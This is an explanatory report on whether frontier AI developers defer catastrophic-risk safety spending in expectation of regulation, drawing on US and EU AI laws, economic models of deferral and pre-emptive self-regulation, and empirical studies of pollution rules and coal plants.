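# Do AI companies leave catastrophic risk to future regulation?

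## What it means to leave safety to future rules, and how one could tell

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Many researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, think such models could contribute to a catastrophe. Someone might use a model to design a biological weapon or disable a power grid, or a developer might lose control of its model. Catastrophic risk here means the chance that an AI system causes mass death or damage on a national or global scale. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent probability to an extinction-level event caused by AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the risk of a catastrophe between 10 and 25 percent.

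Reducing catastrophic risk takes money and time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists necessary steps that include testing a system during development, studying its likely effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. Spending on safety therefore includes not only a research budget but also staff, computing power and the income a company gives up when it holds a product back. The question is whether frontier developers spend too little on preventing catastrophes because they expect governments to set the rules later.

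### Promises, laws and the rules in force

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law requires. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point White House plan that includes independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A company that breaks such a promise may damage its reputation, but no statute penalizes the breach. A law comes with enforcement, such as the fines in New York's RAISE Act of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

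Some promises later become legal duties. Several developers published safety frameworks, policies that match precautions to model capabilities, before any US state required them. California's legislature acknowledged this in *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the AI-law database AGORA. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident, of certain kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. This is a much lower bar than national or global damage. The law also identifies frontier developers by the computing power they use in training (more than 10^26 operations), not by their models' capabilities.

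As of December 2026, binding rules on catastrophic AI risk are in force in California and the European Union. California's law took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its requirements for safety frameworks and outside audits begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The United States has no general federal law on the subject. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that in September Congress had no consensus and the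 president still opposed regulation. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard could follow.

### Deferral and underinvestment

Frontier developers face some rules that already bind them, others with a fixed start date, and a possible federal law whose content nobody knows. Anticipated regulation is a binding rule that firms think likely but that is not yet in force, or whose content is not yet settled. Deferral means that a firm spends less on safety now than it would if it expected no rule. Underinvestment means spending less on safety than would be best for society, whatever the reason.

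Let S(q) be what a firm spends on safety today if it puts the probability of a future rule at q, and let S* be the amount that would be best for society. The firm underinvests if S(q) is less than S*. It defers if S(q) is less than S(0), what it would spend if it put that probability at zero.

Suppose the best amount for a firm to spend on safety, from society's point of view, is $1 billion a year. The firm would spend $400 million if it expected no rule, but the prospect of a rule leads it to spend $300 million. It underinvests by $700 million, of which only $100 million is due to deferral. If the prospect of a rule instead led it to spend $500 million, it would still underinvest by $500 million, but none of that would be due to deferral. Economists have formally modelled why expected rules can push spending either way.

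The remedies also differ. If deferral is most of the problem, a government could help simply by deciding quickly, since firms would stop waiting. In the example, quickly deciding not to regulate would recover $100 million of the missing $700 million.

A company may also defer some precautions and not others. If it expects a law on incident reporting, it has a reason to delay building its reporting system, because the law may require a different one. That expectation gives it no reason to delay protecting its models from theft. Anyone who claims that "AI companies are waiting for regulation" therefore needs to specify which precaution the companies have postponed and which rule they expect to cover it.

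### Other reasons for low spending

Much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it, which economists call a negative externality. Askell and her co-authors illustrate this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Buyers can put some pressure on a carmaker to fix its brakes by shopping elsewhere, but pedestrians can't. With AI, even the buyers' pressure is weak, because few customers can judge how safe a complex model is. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore spend too little on safety, whether or not it has thought about future rules.

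Competition can further reduce spending on safety. If the first company to market gains the most, a company that puts money and time into safety loses ground. When one developer cuts its precautions to move faster, it improves its expected rank and lowers its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut their precautions too. Askell and colleagues describe the result as a collective action problem in which all the companies would gain if all took the precaution, but each loses by taking it alone. They add that the argument holds only if the first mover has at least a moderate advantage, and that late entrants often do better, partly because they know more about the rules they will face.

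A company that releases models quickly and postpones only the precautions looks more like it is racing competitors than waiting for certainty about future rules, since a company that cared mainly about certainty could hold back the product too. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, has given competition as his reason for going ahead. In remarks that Friedman quotes, Musk says he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He does not mention waiting for regulation. This is one executive's account of his own motives, so it is weak evidence about the industry.

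A further explanation concerns damages larger than a firm could ever pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party "judgment proof" when it cannot pay in full what a court holds it liable for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since either takes everything. In Shavell's model a firm chooses a level of care costing x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident causes a loss L, the efficient level of care minimises

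x + p(x)L,

so that the last dollar of care reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. A firm with assets y smaller than L can lose only y. If it is neutral towards risk and liable for every accident it causes, it minimises

x + p(x)y

and stops too early.

Friedman compares Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, with the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. The largest technology companies could probably pay for damage on the scale of Katrina, but not of the pandemic. Suppose a developer is worth $1.6 trillion, its model could cause a $16 trillion disaster, and each further $700 million of precautions halves the chance of that disaster. Efficient care would bring the chance down to about 1 in 16,000. A firm acting in its own interest would stop at about 1 in 1,600, having spent about $2.3 billion less on precautions.

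Insurance does not easily solve this problem. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, so there is little reason to buy it. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing and so has a strong incentive to meet the standard. But Shavell assumes that the legal standard of care equals the efficient level. Courts have no comparable standard for training a frontier model, so his result is less reassuring for AI.

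Finally, a company may spend little on safety because it thinks no rule will come, or that any rule will be ineffective. Friedman describes a "pacing problem" in which AI develops faster than legislatures and agencies can act, so a rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect. For instance, a rule that covered only models above a certain size would miss smaller models that later became just as dangerous. In June 2026 a US executive order set up a review of new models before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the review is voluntary and that the order gives the government no authority to block a launch. An executive could reasonably have concluded that the federal government would not intervene.

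A company that believes no rule will come can look like one that is deferring, because both do little and may say that safety rules are the government's job. But a firm that is sure no rule will come has q equal to zero, so it spends S(0) and its deferral is zero by definition. If a rule then becomes credible, this firm has a new reason to spend more, while a deferring firm has a new reason to spend less. Evidence that companies expected Congress to do nothing therefore counts against the claim that they were leaving safety to Congress.

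These explanations can all be true at once. Harm to outsiders, competition and limited liability all keep S(0) below S*, and deferral is a further drop from S(0) to S(q). Evidence that developers are racing does not rule out that they are also waiting for regulation. But because racing also lowers spending, low spending alone does not show whether they are waiting.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

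Nobody can watch the same company both expecting a rule and not expecting one, so the evidence has to come from changes over time. Acting alone, each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | A rule becomes more likely | Officials settle the rule | Officials drop the rule | Just before the legal deadline | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Spending falls | Spending jumps | Spending recovers | Precautions cluster, after an earlier dip | For an early decision; for or against the rule itself |
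| Harm to outsiders | Little change | Rises to what the rule requires | Little change | Precautions cluster, no earlier dip | Against costly rules |
| Competition to be first | Little change | Rises if rivals must comply too | Little change | Precautions cluster, no earlier dip | For rules that bind all rivals |
| Damages beyond ability to pay | Little change | Rises to what the rule requires | Little change | Precautions cluster, no earlier dip | Against costly rules and compulsory insurance |
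| Belief that no rule will come | Spending rises | Spending rises further | Spending falls back | Precautions cluster, no earlier dip | Against new rules, or none |

The most direct test is whether companies spend more or less on safety when a rule becomes more likely. But an accident or an alarming new model can make a rule more likely and also frighten companies into spending more, so spending could rise even if companies are deferring some precautions. It helps to compare precautions the expected rule would cover with those it would not, or companies it would apply to with companies it would not.

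If a company's safety work increases sharply soon after a rule is settled, that suggests the company had been waiting to learn what the rule required. A company that merely complies can leave the work until shortly before the deadline. New York's legislature passed its law in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December and signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so if companies had been deferring, their safety work should increase sharply from about April 2026. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the law with California's. Because California's rules already applied, a large increase is unlikely in this case.

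Doubt about a rule can also end because officials abandon it. If companies were deferring safety spending until the rule was settled, that spending should then rise, which no other explanation predicts. A company no longer risks paying for the wrong equipment or procedures, so it returns to what it would have spent with no rule in prospect. Such a rise would be strong evidence of deferral. The absence of a rise would be weaker evidence against it, because the political change that leads officials to abandon a rule often reduces public pressure on companies at the same time.

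Clustering before a deadline is easy to spot, but people can read too much into it, because any company that would not take a precaution unprompted will tend to take it just before the law compels it. The cluster shows that the law changed behaviour, but not that the prospect of the law had lowered spending beforehand. Showing that requires evidence of the dip, a fall in spending below its earlier level while the rule was pending.

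Data on safety spending are scarce. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but not how much they spend. Observers often have to rely on indirect evidence, such as when a company adopted a precaution, how large its safety team is, or whether it delayed a release.

Lobbying is better documented, but harder to interpret. Companies in a race have a reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone. Microsoft did something like this in 2018 when it called for regulation of facial recognition, which would have made its competitors pay for safeguards too. A company that publicly says it is waiting for government rules and then works to defeat each proposal is hard to describe as leaving safety to future regulation, because it is trying to prevent that regulation. Support for a bill needs the same scrutiny, because a developer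 that endorses a mild federal law may want it for its own sake or as a replacement for stricter state laws.

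## How an expected rule changes what a firm spends today

A firm that expects a rule may delay a safeguard in case the government ends up requiring a different one. Or it may install the safeguard early, hoping to avoid a larger bill later. A simple two-period model can show when each reason is stronger. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

### A two-period model

In the first period, a firm can install a safeguard at a cost of K, which it cannot recover. The safeguard gives the firm a private benefit of b₁ in the first period and b₂ in the second, for example because customers trust the product more. Between the two periods, there is a probability p that a government adopts a rule. (This probability was q in the definition of deferral above. From here on, q is the chance that a safeguard installed early will satisfy the rule.) If the government adopts the rule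 and the firm has no safeguard that satisfies it, it must pay R to comply.

The model has no discounting, so a dollar in the second period counts as much as a dollar in the first. It also assumes that b₂ is less than K, so a firm that has waited will not buy the safeguard in the second period unless a rule requires it to.

A firm that installs the safeguard early can expect

b₁ + b₂ − K − p(1 − q)R,

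because it pays R only if a rule arrives that its safeguard does not meet. A firm that waits can expect

p(b₂ − R),

because it has a safeguard in the second period only if a rule makes it buy one. Acting early is better if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

b₁ + (1 − p)b₂ + pqR > K.

The left side is the gain from acting early, before subtracting the cost. When a rule becomes more likely, this gain rises if qR is greater than b₂ and falls if qR is less than b₂. If a rule arrives, the firm will have a safeguard in the second period whether or not it acted early, so b₂ is no longer a reason to have done so. Acting early still gives the firm a chance q of saving R.

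Suppose K is 10 and R is 13:

| Private benefits (b₁, b₂) | Probability of a rule (p) | Chance that an early safeguard satisfies it (q) | Gain from acting early | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | 0 | – | 12 | Invests |
| 6, 6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8.24 | Defers |
| 6, 6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 16.56 | Invests |
| 3, 3 | 0 | – | 6 | Does not invest |
| 3, 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.64 | Does not invest |
| 3, 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 12.96 | Invests |

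A firm with benefits of 6 in each period would install the safeguard if it expected no rule. It waits if a rule is likely and an early safeguard would probably not comply. In this example, a firm that acted early would pay 10 for the first safeguard and have a 72% chance of having to pay 13 for a second. The option value of waiting is what a firm gains by delaying a cost it cannot recover until it knows what the rule will be. Here it is 1.76, the 10 saved by not installing early minus the 8.24 the firm could expect to gain from doing so. US power plants that waited for a court ruling were in a similar position.

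If q is 0.1, this firm defers when it thinks a rule is more than about 43% likely. If p, the probability of a rule, is 0.8, it defers only when q is below about 0.27. A government that is not ready to pass a rule could therefore reduce deferral by promising to accept certain safeguards if firms adopt them now. If firms believed the promise and q rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the gain from acting early would be 10.32 and the firm would invest.

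The firm with benefits of 3 gains too little from the safeguard to install it when it expects no rule. Its S(0) is therefore zero, so expecting a rule cannot reduce its spending. It invests only when it expects a rule that its early safeguard would probably satisfy.

For precautions against catastrophe, b₁ and b₂ are small because a catastrophe harms outsiders and the company's liability is limited, as described above. If a precaution only makes a catastrophe less likely, a company may never have planned to pay for it, so the prospect of a rule can only increase what it spends on it. Deferral is more plausible for precautions that also serve the company's own interests, such as protecting its models from theft.

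### Stricter rules and rivals' costs

The model treats the rule's content as independent of what the firm does, but officials may learn what is feasible by watching firms. This can create a ratchet effect, in which a firm that shows an improvement is possible risks inviting a stricter rule, so it has an incentive to hold the improvement back.

For the firm in the third row of the table, acting early is worth 16.56. But if officials who have seen the safeguard work would add a further requirement to any eventual rule, and that requirement would cost the firm more than 8.2, the firm does better to wait. This is also deferral, since the firm would have installed the safeguard had it expected no rule. Settling the rule may not end the deferral, because a firm that expects officials to tighten the rule again still has a reason to hide what it can do. This incentive is likely to be strongest for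 research into new safeguards, since officials learn little when a firm adopts a well-known one. It could arise for any firm looking for a safer alternative to its own product, as DuPont did when it researched replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals.

A firm that is ahead of its rivals may want a stricter rule. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied a voluntary US programme to cut toxic pollution, note that firms' voluntary cuts may prompt tighter standards that raise their rivals' costs. Parella argues in *Levelling the Field Through Transnational Regulation* that companies facing stricter rules than their rivals may support international regulation that spreads the cost. She adds that this difference is not enough on its own, and that how strongly a company wants the regulation also depends on other factors, such as how global its business is.

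The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out the business a company loses when it alone pays for a safeguard. Suppose the firm with benefits of 6 would lose 3 to its rivals in each period when they did not have to match it. If it expected no rule, it would expect net benefits of 3 in each period and would not invest. It would invest if it expected a rule that its safeguard would probably satisfy.

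Competition had already reduced this firm's spending to zero, so the prospect of a rule did not lower it. An executive there could still truthfully say that the company will act once everyone has to, which would sound like deferral.

### Restraint meant to keep a rule away

So far p has been outside the firm's control, but firms can try to lower it. Pre-emptive self-regulation is voluntary restraint meant to make a binding rule less likely or milder. The standard economic model of it comes from Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a 1998 working paper published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000.

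The model has three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and they cannot reverse the choice. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a mandatory standard, which takes time and money. If they do, the firms lobby against them, and the balance of pressure determines the standard. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

Because organising and lobbying for a standard is costly for consumers, firms can avoid one by offering a voluntary cut that is worth less to them. In a simplified example, consumers could win a standard worth 10 to them, but organising and lobbying would cost them 4. They will accept any voluntary cut worth at least 6, so the firms can offer exactly that. If organising costs fall, the threat of regulation grows and the firms must offer more. If those costs fall far enough, the firms may find it cheaper to offer nothing and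 fight the standard. If organising costs are very high, consumers won't lobby whatever the firms do, so the firms need not offer anything.

Firms that cannot coordinate will restrain themselves less, because each would like the others to pay for preventing the rule. But when the cut needed to prevent the rule is small, each firm may still be willing to contribute, because the effort would fail without its contribution.

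This kind of restraint is the opposite of deferral, since the firm spends more than it would if it expected no rule, but it can still leave society with too little protection. Maxwell and his co-authors show that when consumers outnumber firms, lobbying produces a weaker standard than would be best for society, and self-regulation may end up even further from the best level. They also find that when firms pre-empt a rule, both firms and consumers are better off than if consumers had fought for the rule and firms had not acted first. This result holds only if one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. It also depends on consumers knowing how pollution affects them, and AI companies' customers are much less able to judge the risk of a catastrophe.

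The model also suggests that a company can influence q. If firms have invested in equipment that can cut pollution only by a certain amount, a stricter standard would force them to scrap it, so Maxwell and colleagues expect them to try harder to pre-empt regulation. An AI company that has built its safety procedures around one approach would likewise have a reason to lobby for a law that accepts them.

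*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) later added uncertainty about whether a proposed law would pass. In its model, an industry can cut pollution by V at an unrecoverable cost of V². If an advocacy group then pays k to campaign, a regulator proposes a mandatory cut of ½, and the proposal passes with probability s. To keep the group from campaigning, the industry must cut pollution by ½ − k/s. If it does nothing, its expected cost is s/4.

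Suppose k is 0.05. If the law has a 15% chance of passing, a voluntary cut of about 0.17 will keep the group out, and the industry makes it because it is cheap. At 50%, the industry would have to cut 0.4 at a cost of 0.16. Doing nothing has a lower expected cost, 0.125, so the industry makes no cut. At 90%, it must cut about 0.44 at a cost of about 0.2. Doing nothing now has a higher expected cost, 0.225, so the industry makes the cut. Raising the chance that the law passes can therefore increase or reduce voluntary cuts.

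The most direct test for deferral is whether spending falls as a rule becomes more likely, but such a fall can also mean that the industry has given up on pre-empting the rule. In the example, voluntary effort falls from 0.17 to zero as the chance of a law rises from 15% to 50%. The industry would also have made no effort if it had expected no law, so it has not deferred anything it would otherwise have done.

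Lyon and Maxwell also consider an industry that does not know how much a campaign would cost the group. If the possible costs are close together and the law has a good chance of passing, the industry may do enough to deter a campaign even if the group's costs are at the low end. They suggest that this uncertainty could explain why some US companies cut greenhouse gas emissions in the early 2000s, when the federal government rejected mandatory limits.

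### Evidence from toxic pollution

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in the United States. A 1986 law required companies to report their releases, and the government first published the data in 1989. The data made it easier for citizens to organise, so the theory predicts that firms would cut their releases to head off regulation. Total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no rule required the cuts.

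The economists compared states to see whether the threat of regulation had contributed. They measured the threat by the number of members per 1,000 residents in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Because pollution might affect membership, they used membership figures predicted from other factors, such as education and voting.

One additional member per 1,000 residents was associated with a fall of 0.018 in the ratio of releases to the value of manufacturing shipments, or about 5% of the average ratio of 0.357. That is a modest difference, given that the average state had only 2.2 members per 1,000 residents and one more would be an increase of almost half. With other factors held constant, the ratio also fell in all states by about 0.033 a year, which over five years adds up to almost half of the average ratio. This trend may partly reflect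 a growing threat of regulation everywhere, but it may also reflect better technology.

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency announced the 33/50 Program, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. There were no penalties for missing these targets. Between 1991 and 1994 releases of these chemicals fell by 42%, while releases of the other chemicals that companies had to report fell by 22%. Maxwell and colleagues think the programme may have signalled that federal regulation was coming. But it also offered companies good publicity and some technical help, so the difference can't be attributed to the threat of regulation alone.

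Investors may also have influenced these cuts. Firms whose share prices fell most when the government first published the data later reduced their releases more than other firms in their industry did. They may have been responding to the threat of regulation or to pressure from shareholders. Conservation group membership is similarly hard to interpret, because a state with many members also has many customers and neighbours who object to pollution.

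Later research has not settled how much voluntary programmes achieve. According to Penn State, researchers studied 8,670 plants to explain why earlier findings were inconsistent. Such programmes can bring environmental gains, "but in a limited way", according to the magazine Resources (2007). The toxic-release data support the claim that firms do more when they feel threatened by regulation, but the measured effect is small.

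### Whether restraint weakens demand for rules

Self-regulation can head off a binding rule only if it reduces support for one. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter environmental regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

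In a later summary, Malhotra (2019) gives the example of plastic packaging, where a shallow measure would have companies use 30% recycled content in their containers and a deep one 70%. Either half of the companies or all of them might take part. In the researchers' simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases if companies did nothing, 16% if all companies took shallow measures, and 4% if all took deep ones. Most of the political benefit thus came from getting every company to take part, and stricter measures added little. Full participation should be easier to achieve in frontier AI than in packaging, because there are so few developers.

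But *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) found much weaker effects in two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In the first, telling people about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on their support for a bottle deposit law. The second concerned insecticides that harm bees, the issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect. Learning about Walmart's voluntary efforts raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. People thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, a belief associated with more support for regulation, but they also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support.

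Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry acts. They found no effect in the full sample and a fall of less than 2 points among participants who passed a check on whether the experiment had worked as intended. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler found that public support for legislation can rise when companies announce changes to their practices, though the effect depends on people's politics.

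The case that voluntary measures reduce the general public's demand for regulation is therefore weak. Activists and officials may respond differently, since Malhotra and colleagues found effects in both groups. Kim and colleagues studied only the public and say their results reveal little about direct lobbying or activists' campaigns.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment in seven countries. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, and government authority to private authority. People who trusted technology firms were not significantly less supportive of regulation, so a company that wins the public's trust might not weaken demand for rules. The survey did not test whether companies' promises change people's minds.

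A firm's voluntary restraint can also reduce officials' incentive to push a law through. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator who can raise the probability of a law by putting in more effort, for example by gathering evidence for legislators. Suppose the law would be worth 10 to society, and raising its probability to p takes effort equivalent to 10p². The regulator will choose a probability of 50%. If the firm first takes voluntary measures worth 4, the law would add only 6, and the regulator will choose 30%.

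If legislation is the regulator's only option, self-regulation makes society better off in this model. But a regulator may first try to negotiate a voluntary agreement, and the firm will accept a more demanding one if a law is likely to follow failed talks. Self-regulation makes a law less likely, so the firm gets a milder agreement and society ends up worse off than if the firm had not regulated itself. This result depends on the regulator being able to influence whether a law passes. If the regulator can influence only how strict the law is, self-regulation leaves society neither better nor worse off.

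*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, models regulation, boycotts and voluntary restraint. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A company could therefore spend more today because it expects a rule, yet society could still get adequate protection later than it otherwise would.

### Models of AI safety regulation

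Two recent papers model AI safety regulation directly. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a developer builds a general-purpose model and a second company adapts it for a particular use. Before either invests, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. The developer brings the model to safety level β₀, and the second company can raise it to β₁. In the simplest version, revenue equals β₁, the developer's cost is β₀², and the second company's cost is (β₁ − β₀)².

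If the two companies split the revenue equally and face no regulation, the developer chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the second company raises it to 0.5. If the regulator requires the second company to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the second company will still find it barely worthwhile to do all the work itself. The final level falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the second company's profit falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing. The paper proves that for any fixed split in which both companies get some revenue, some weak rule on the second company alone will reduce safety in this way.

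A stronger rule on both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the second company must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Without the rule, each company would be tempted to do less than it had agreed to. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation. This differs from wanting to burden competitors, because the rule here binds business partners.

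In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers a market in which one AI provider sells model access to several competing firms. Safety failures cost these firms money, and both the firms and the provider can reduce failures by paying for more safety training. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates do not capture the full value of its safety work to the firms.

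Tsoy finds that minimum standards for the firms do not backfire. A standard below the level they would choose anyway has no effect, and a higher one never reduces investment. Very strict standards do reduce profits, and could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events may also matter. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies divide the revenue before the developer invests, so the developer keeps its share even if it does no safety work. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after investing, so it has less to gain from cutting back.

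Neither paper models the expectation of a rule. In both, companies know before they invest what the rule requires and that the regulator will enforce it. In terms of the two-period model, p is either zero or one, and companies don't have to guess whether an early safeguard will count. Safety falls in Laufer and colleagues' model because the developer leaves the work to another company rather than to a later date, so the fall is not deferral. Tsoy also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller failures, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice.

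## US power plants that waited for a court ruling

For more than three years, the owners of some American coal plants did not know whether a new pollution rule would apply to their plants, while owners of plants in neighbouring states could be much surer that it would. Economists have compared the two groups to see how doubt about a rule affects spending on safeguards.

### The Clean Air Interstate Rule

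In May 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which aimed to reduce sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants in 28 eastern states. Sulphur dioxide harms the lungs and contributes to acid rain. Coal plants already needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and could buy and sell these permits. Plants covered by the new rule would need two permits per ton from January 2010.

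A plant could prepare by installing a scrubber, which often removes more than 90% of the sulphur dioxide from its exhaust. Scrubbers are expensive to build but cheap to run, and a company that turns out not to need one cannot get its money back. A plant could also switch to low-sulphur coal, which has a low upfront cost but a higher annual cost, or buy permits.

The rule rewarded plants that cut their emissions early, because they could sell their spare permits or save them, and permits issued before 2010 would still cover a full ton each after the rule took effect. Permit prices rose as soon as the EPA announced the rule. Plants subject to the rule cut their total sulphur dioxide emissions by more than half in the five years before it took effect.

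Several states and companies sued. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, which lie on the edge of the region, argued that the rule should not include them because their pollution did not significantly affect air quality in other states. North Carolina objected to the permit trading, and some utilities disputed the EPA's authority to demand two permits per ton. In July 2008 a federal appeals court blocked the rule everywhere, but in December it let the rule stand while the EPA corrected it. The court exempted Minnesota but not Florida or Texas.

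The court might have struck down the whole rule, which would have freed all the covered plants from it. Plants in Florida, Minnesota and Texas had an additional chance of escaping the rule, because the court might have exempted their states alone. This added uncertainty makes it possible to compare them with covered plants in other states.

### What the plants did

Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, a working paper later published with revised figures, compared coal units (individual boilers) in the three contesting states with units in the other covered states and in states outside the rule. Average emission rates, in pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat, changed as follows:

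| Units | Number | Rate in 2004 | Rate in 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other covered states | 880 | 1.41 | 1.08 | −0.33 |
| Contesting states | 81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 |
| States outside the rule | 200 | 0.57 | 0.53 | −0.04 |

These averages exaggerate the effect of the lawsuit because units in the contesting states had less pollution left to cut. They were newer and cleaner to begin with, and 40% of them already had scrubbers in 2004, compared with 15% in the other covered states.

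Dorsey therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed, so that lasting differences between plants do not affect the result. The method assumes that without the lawsuit the groups would have changed by similar amounts. Some evidence supports this assumption. Emission rates had been nearly flat in every group for the four years before the announcement, and when an earlier sulphur dioxide programme tightened in 2000, units in the three states had responded much like the others.

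By this method, units in the contesting states cut their emission rates by 0.13 pounds less than other covered units did. When Dorsey matched them with covered units of similar age, location and initial emissions, the gap was about 0.1 pounds. The gap also appears among companies that ran plants both in the contesting states and elsewhere, which counts against the explanation that companies in the three states disliked cutting pollution and their states sued for that reason.

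Among units with no scrubber in 2004, those in the contesting states were 12 percentage points less likely than other covered units to have one by 2009. Some of their owners seem to have bought low-sulphur coal instead, a step they could reverse if the court exempted them. The average sulphur content of coal in these states fell while the case was pending and rose again after the ruling. The statistical evidence for this switch is weak, and the change is not significant when Dorsey controls for fixed differences between plants.

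In 2010, units in Florida and Texas became more likely than other covered units to install scrubbers. A scrubber usually takes one to two years to install, so the timing fits decisions made soon after the December 2008 ruling. Minnesota had only nine units without scrubbers, and none of them installed one in the next two years.

In the published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), Dorsey estimates that plants less likely to face the rule reduced pollution by 13% less on average, and that uncertainty about the rule added $124 million to compliance costs. Dorsey had put the added cost at $386 million in January 2017 and $252 million that April. The April figure consisted of $333 million in permits that plants in Florida and Texas could have avoided by installing scrubbers sooner, minus $81 million that Minnesota's plants saved by not buying scrubbers they turned out not to need. Because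 the cost estimate changed so much between versions, it is less reliable than the direction of the effect.

The lawsuit had a larger effect on units that sold electricity at market prices. They fell short of comparable covered units by about 0.24 pounds, compared with about 0.07 for units whose prices were set by state regulators. Regulators often let a utility recover the cost of approved equipment from its customers, so the utility risks less by building early, and its choices may be weaker evidence of what it expects. In a study of US power generation from 2008 to 2019, Aspuru found that regulators approved upgrades to coal plants mainly to support local mines.

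### The mercury rule

In 2012 the EPA finalised the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which limited emissions of mercury, arsenic and other poisons from coal plants. Plants had to comply by 2015, though many received extensions to 2016. Several states sued, and in 2015 the Supreme Court told the EPA to justify the rule better but left it in force.

In *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2025) used plant owners' actions to estimate how likely the owners thought the government was to enforce the rule.

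The economists studied 310 coal units that sold electricity at market prices. They first estimated how much each unit could earn, using hourly data on output, electricity prices and fuel costs. Each year, a unit's owner could install pollution controls, close the unit, or keep running it and wait. An owner who thinks a court may cancel a rule has more reason to wait.

To see how owners behave when a rule is certain, the economists looked at 93 units in states with their own mercury rules. State legislatures had passed some of these rules, and agencies had generally written the others together with the industry. The economists found only one lawsuit against them, which failed within about a month. They then calculated which beliefs about federal enforcement would best explain the choices of the owners of the other 217 units. Gowrisankaran and colleagues report these results:

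| Year | Estimated belief that the rule would be enforced | Units that installed controls | Units that closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 100% | 2 | 23 |
| 2013 | 74% | 1 | 18 |
| 2014 | 43% | 2 | 7 |
| 2015 | 100% | 9 | 21 |

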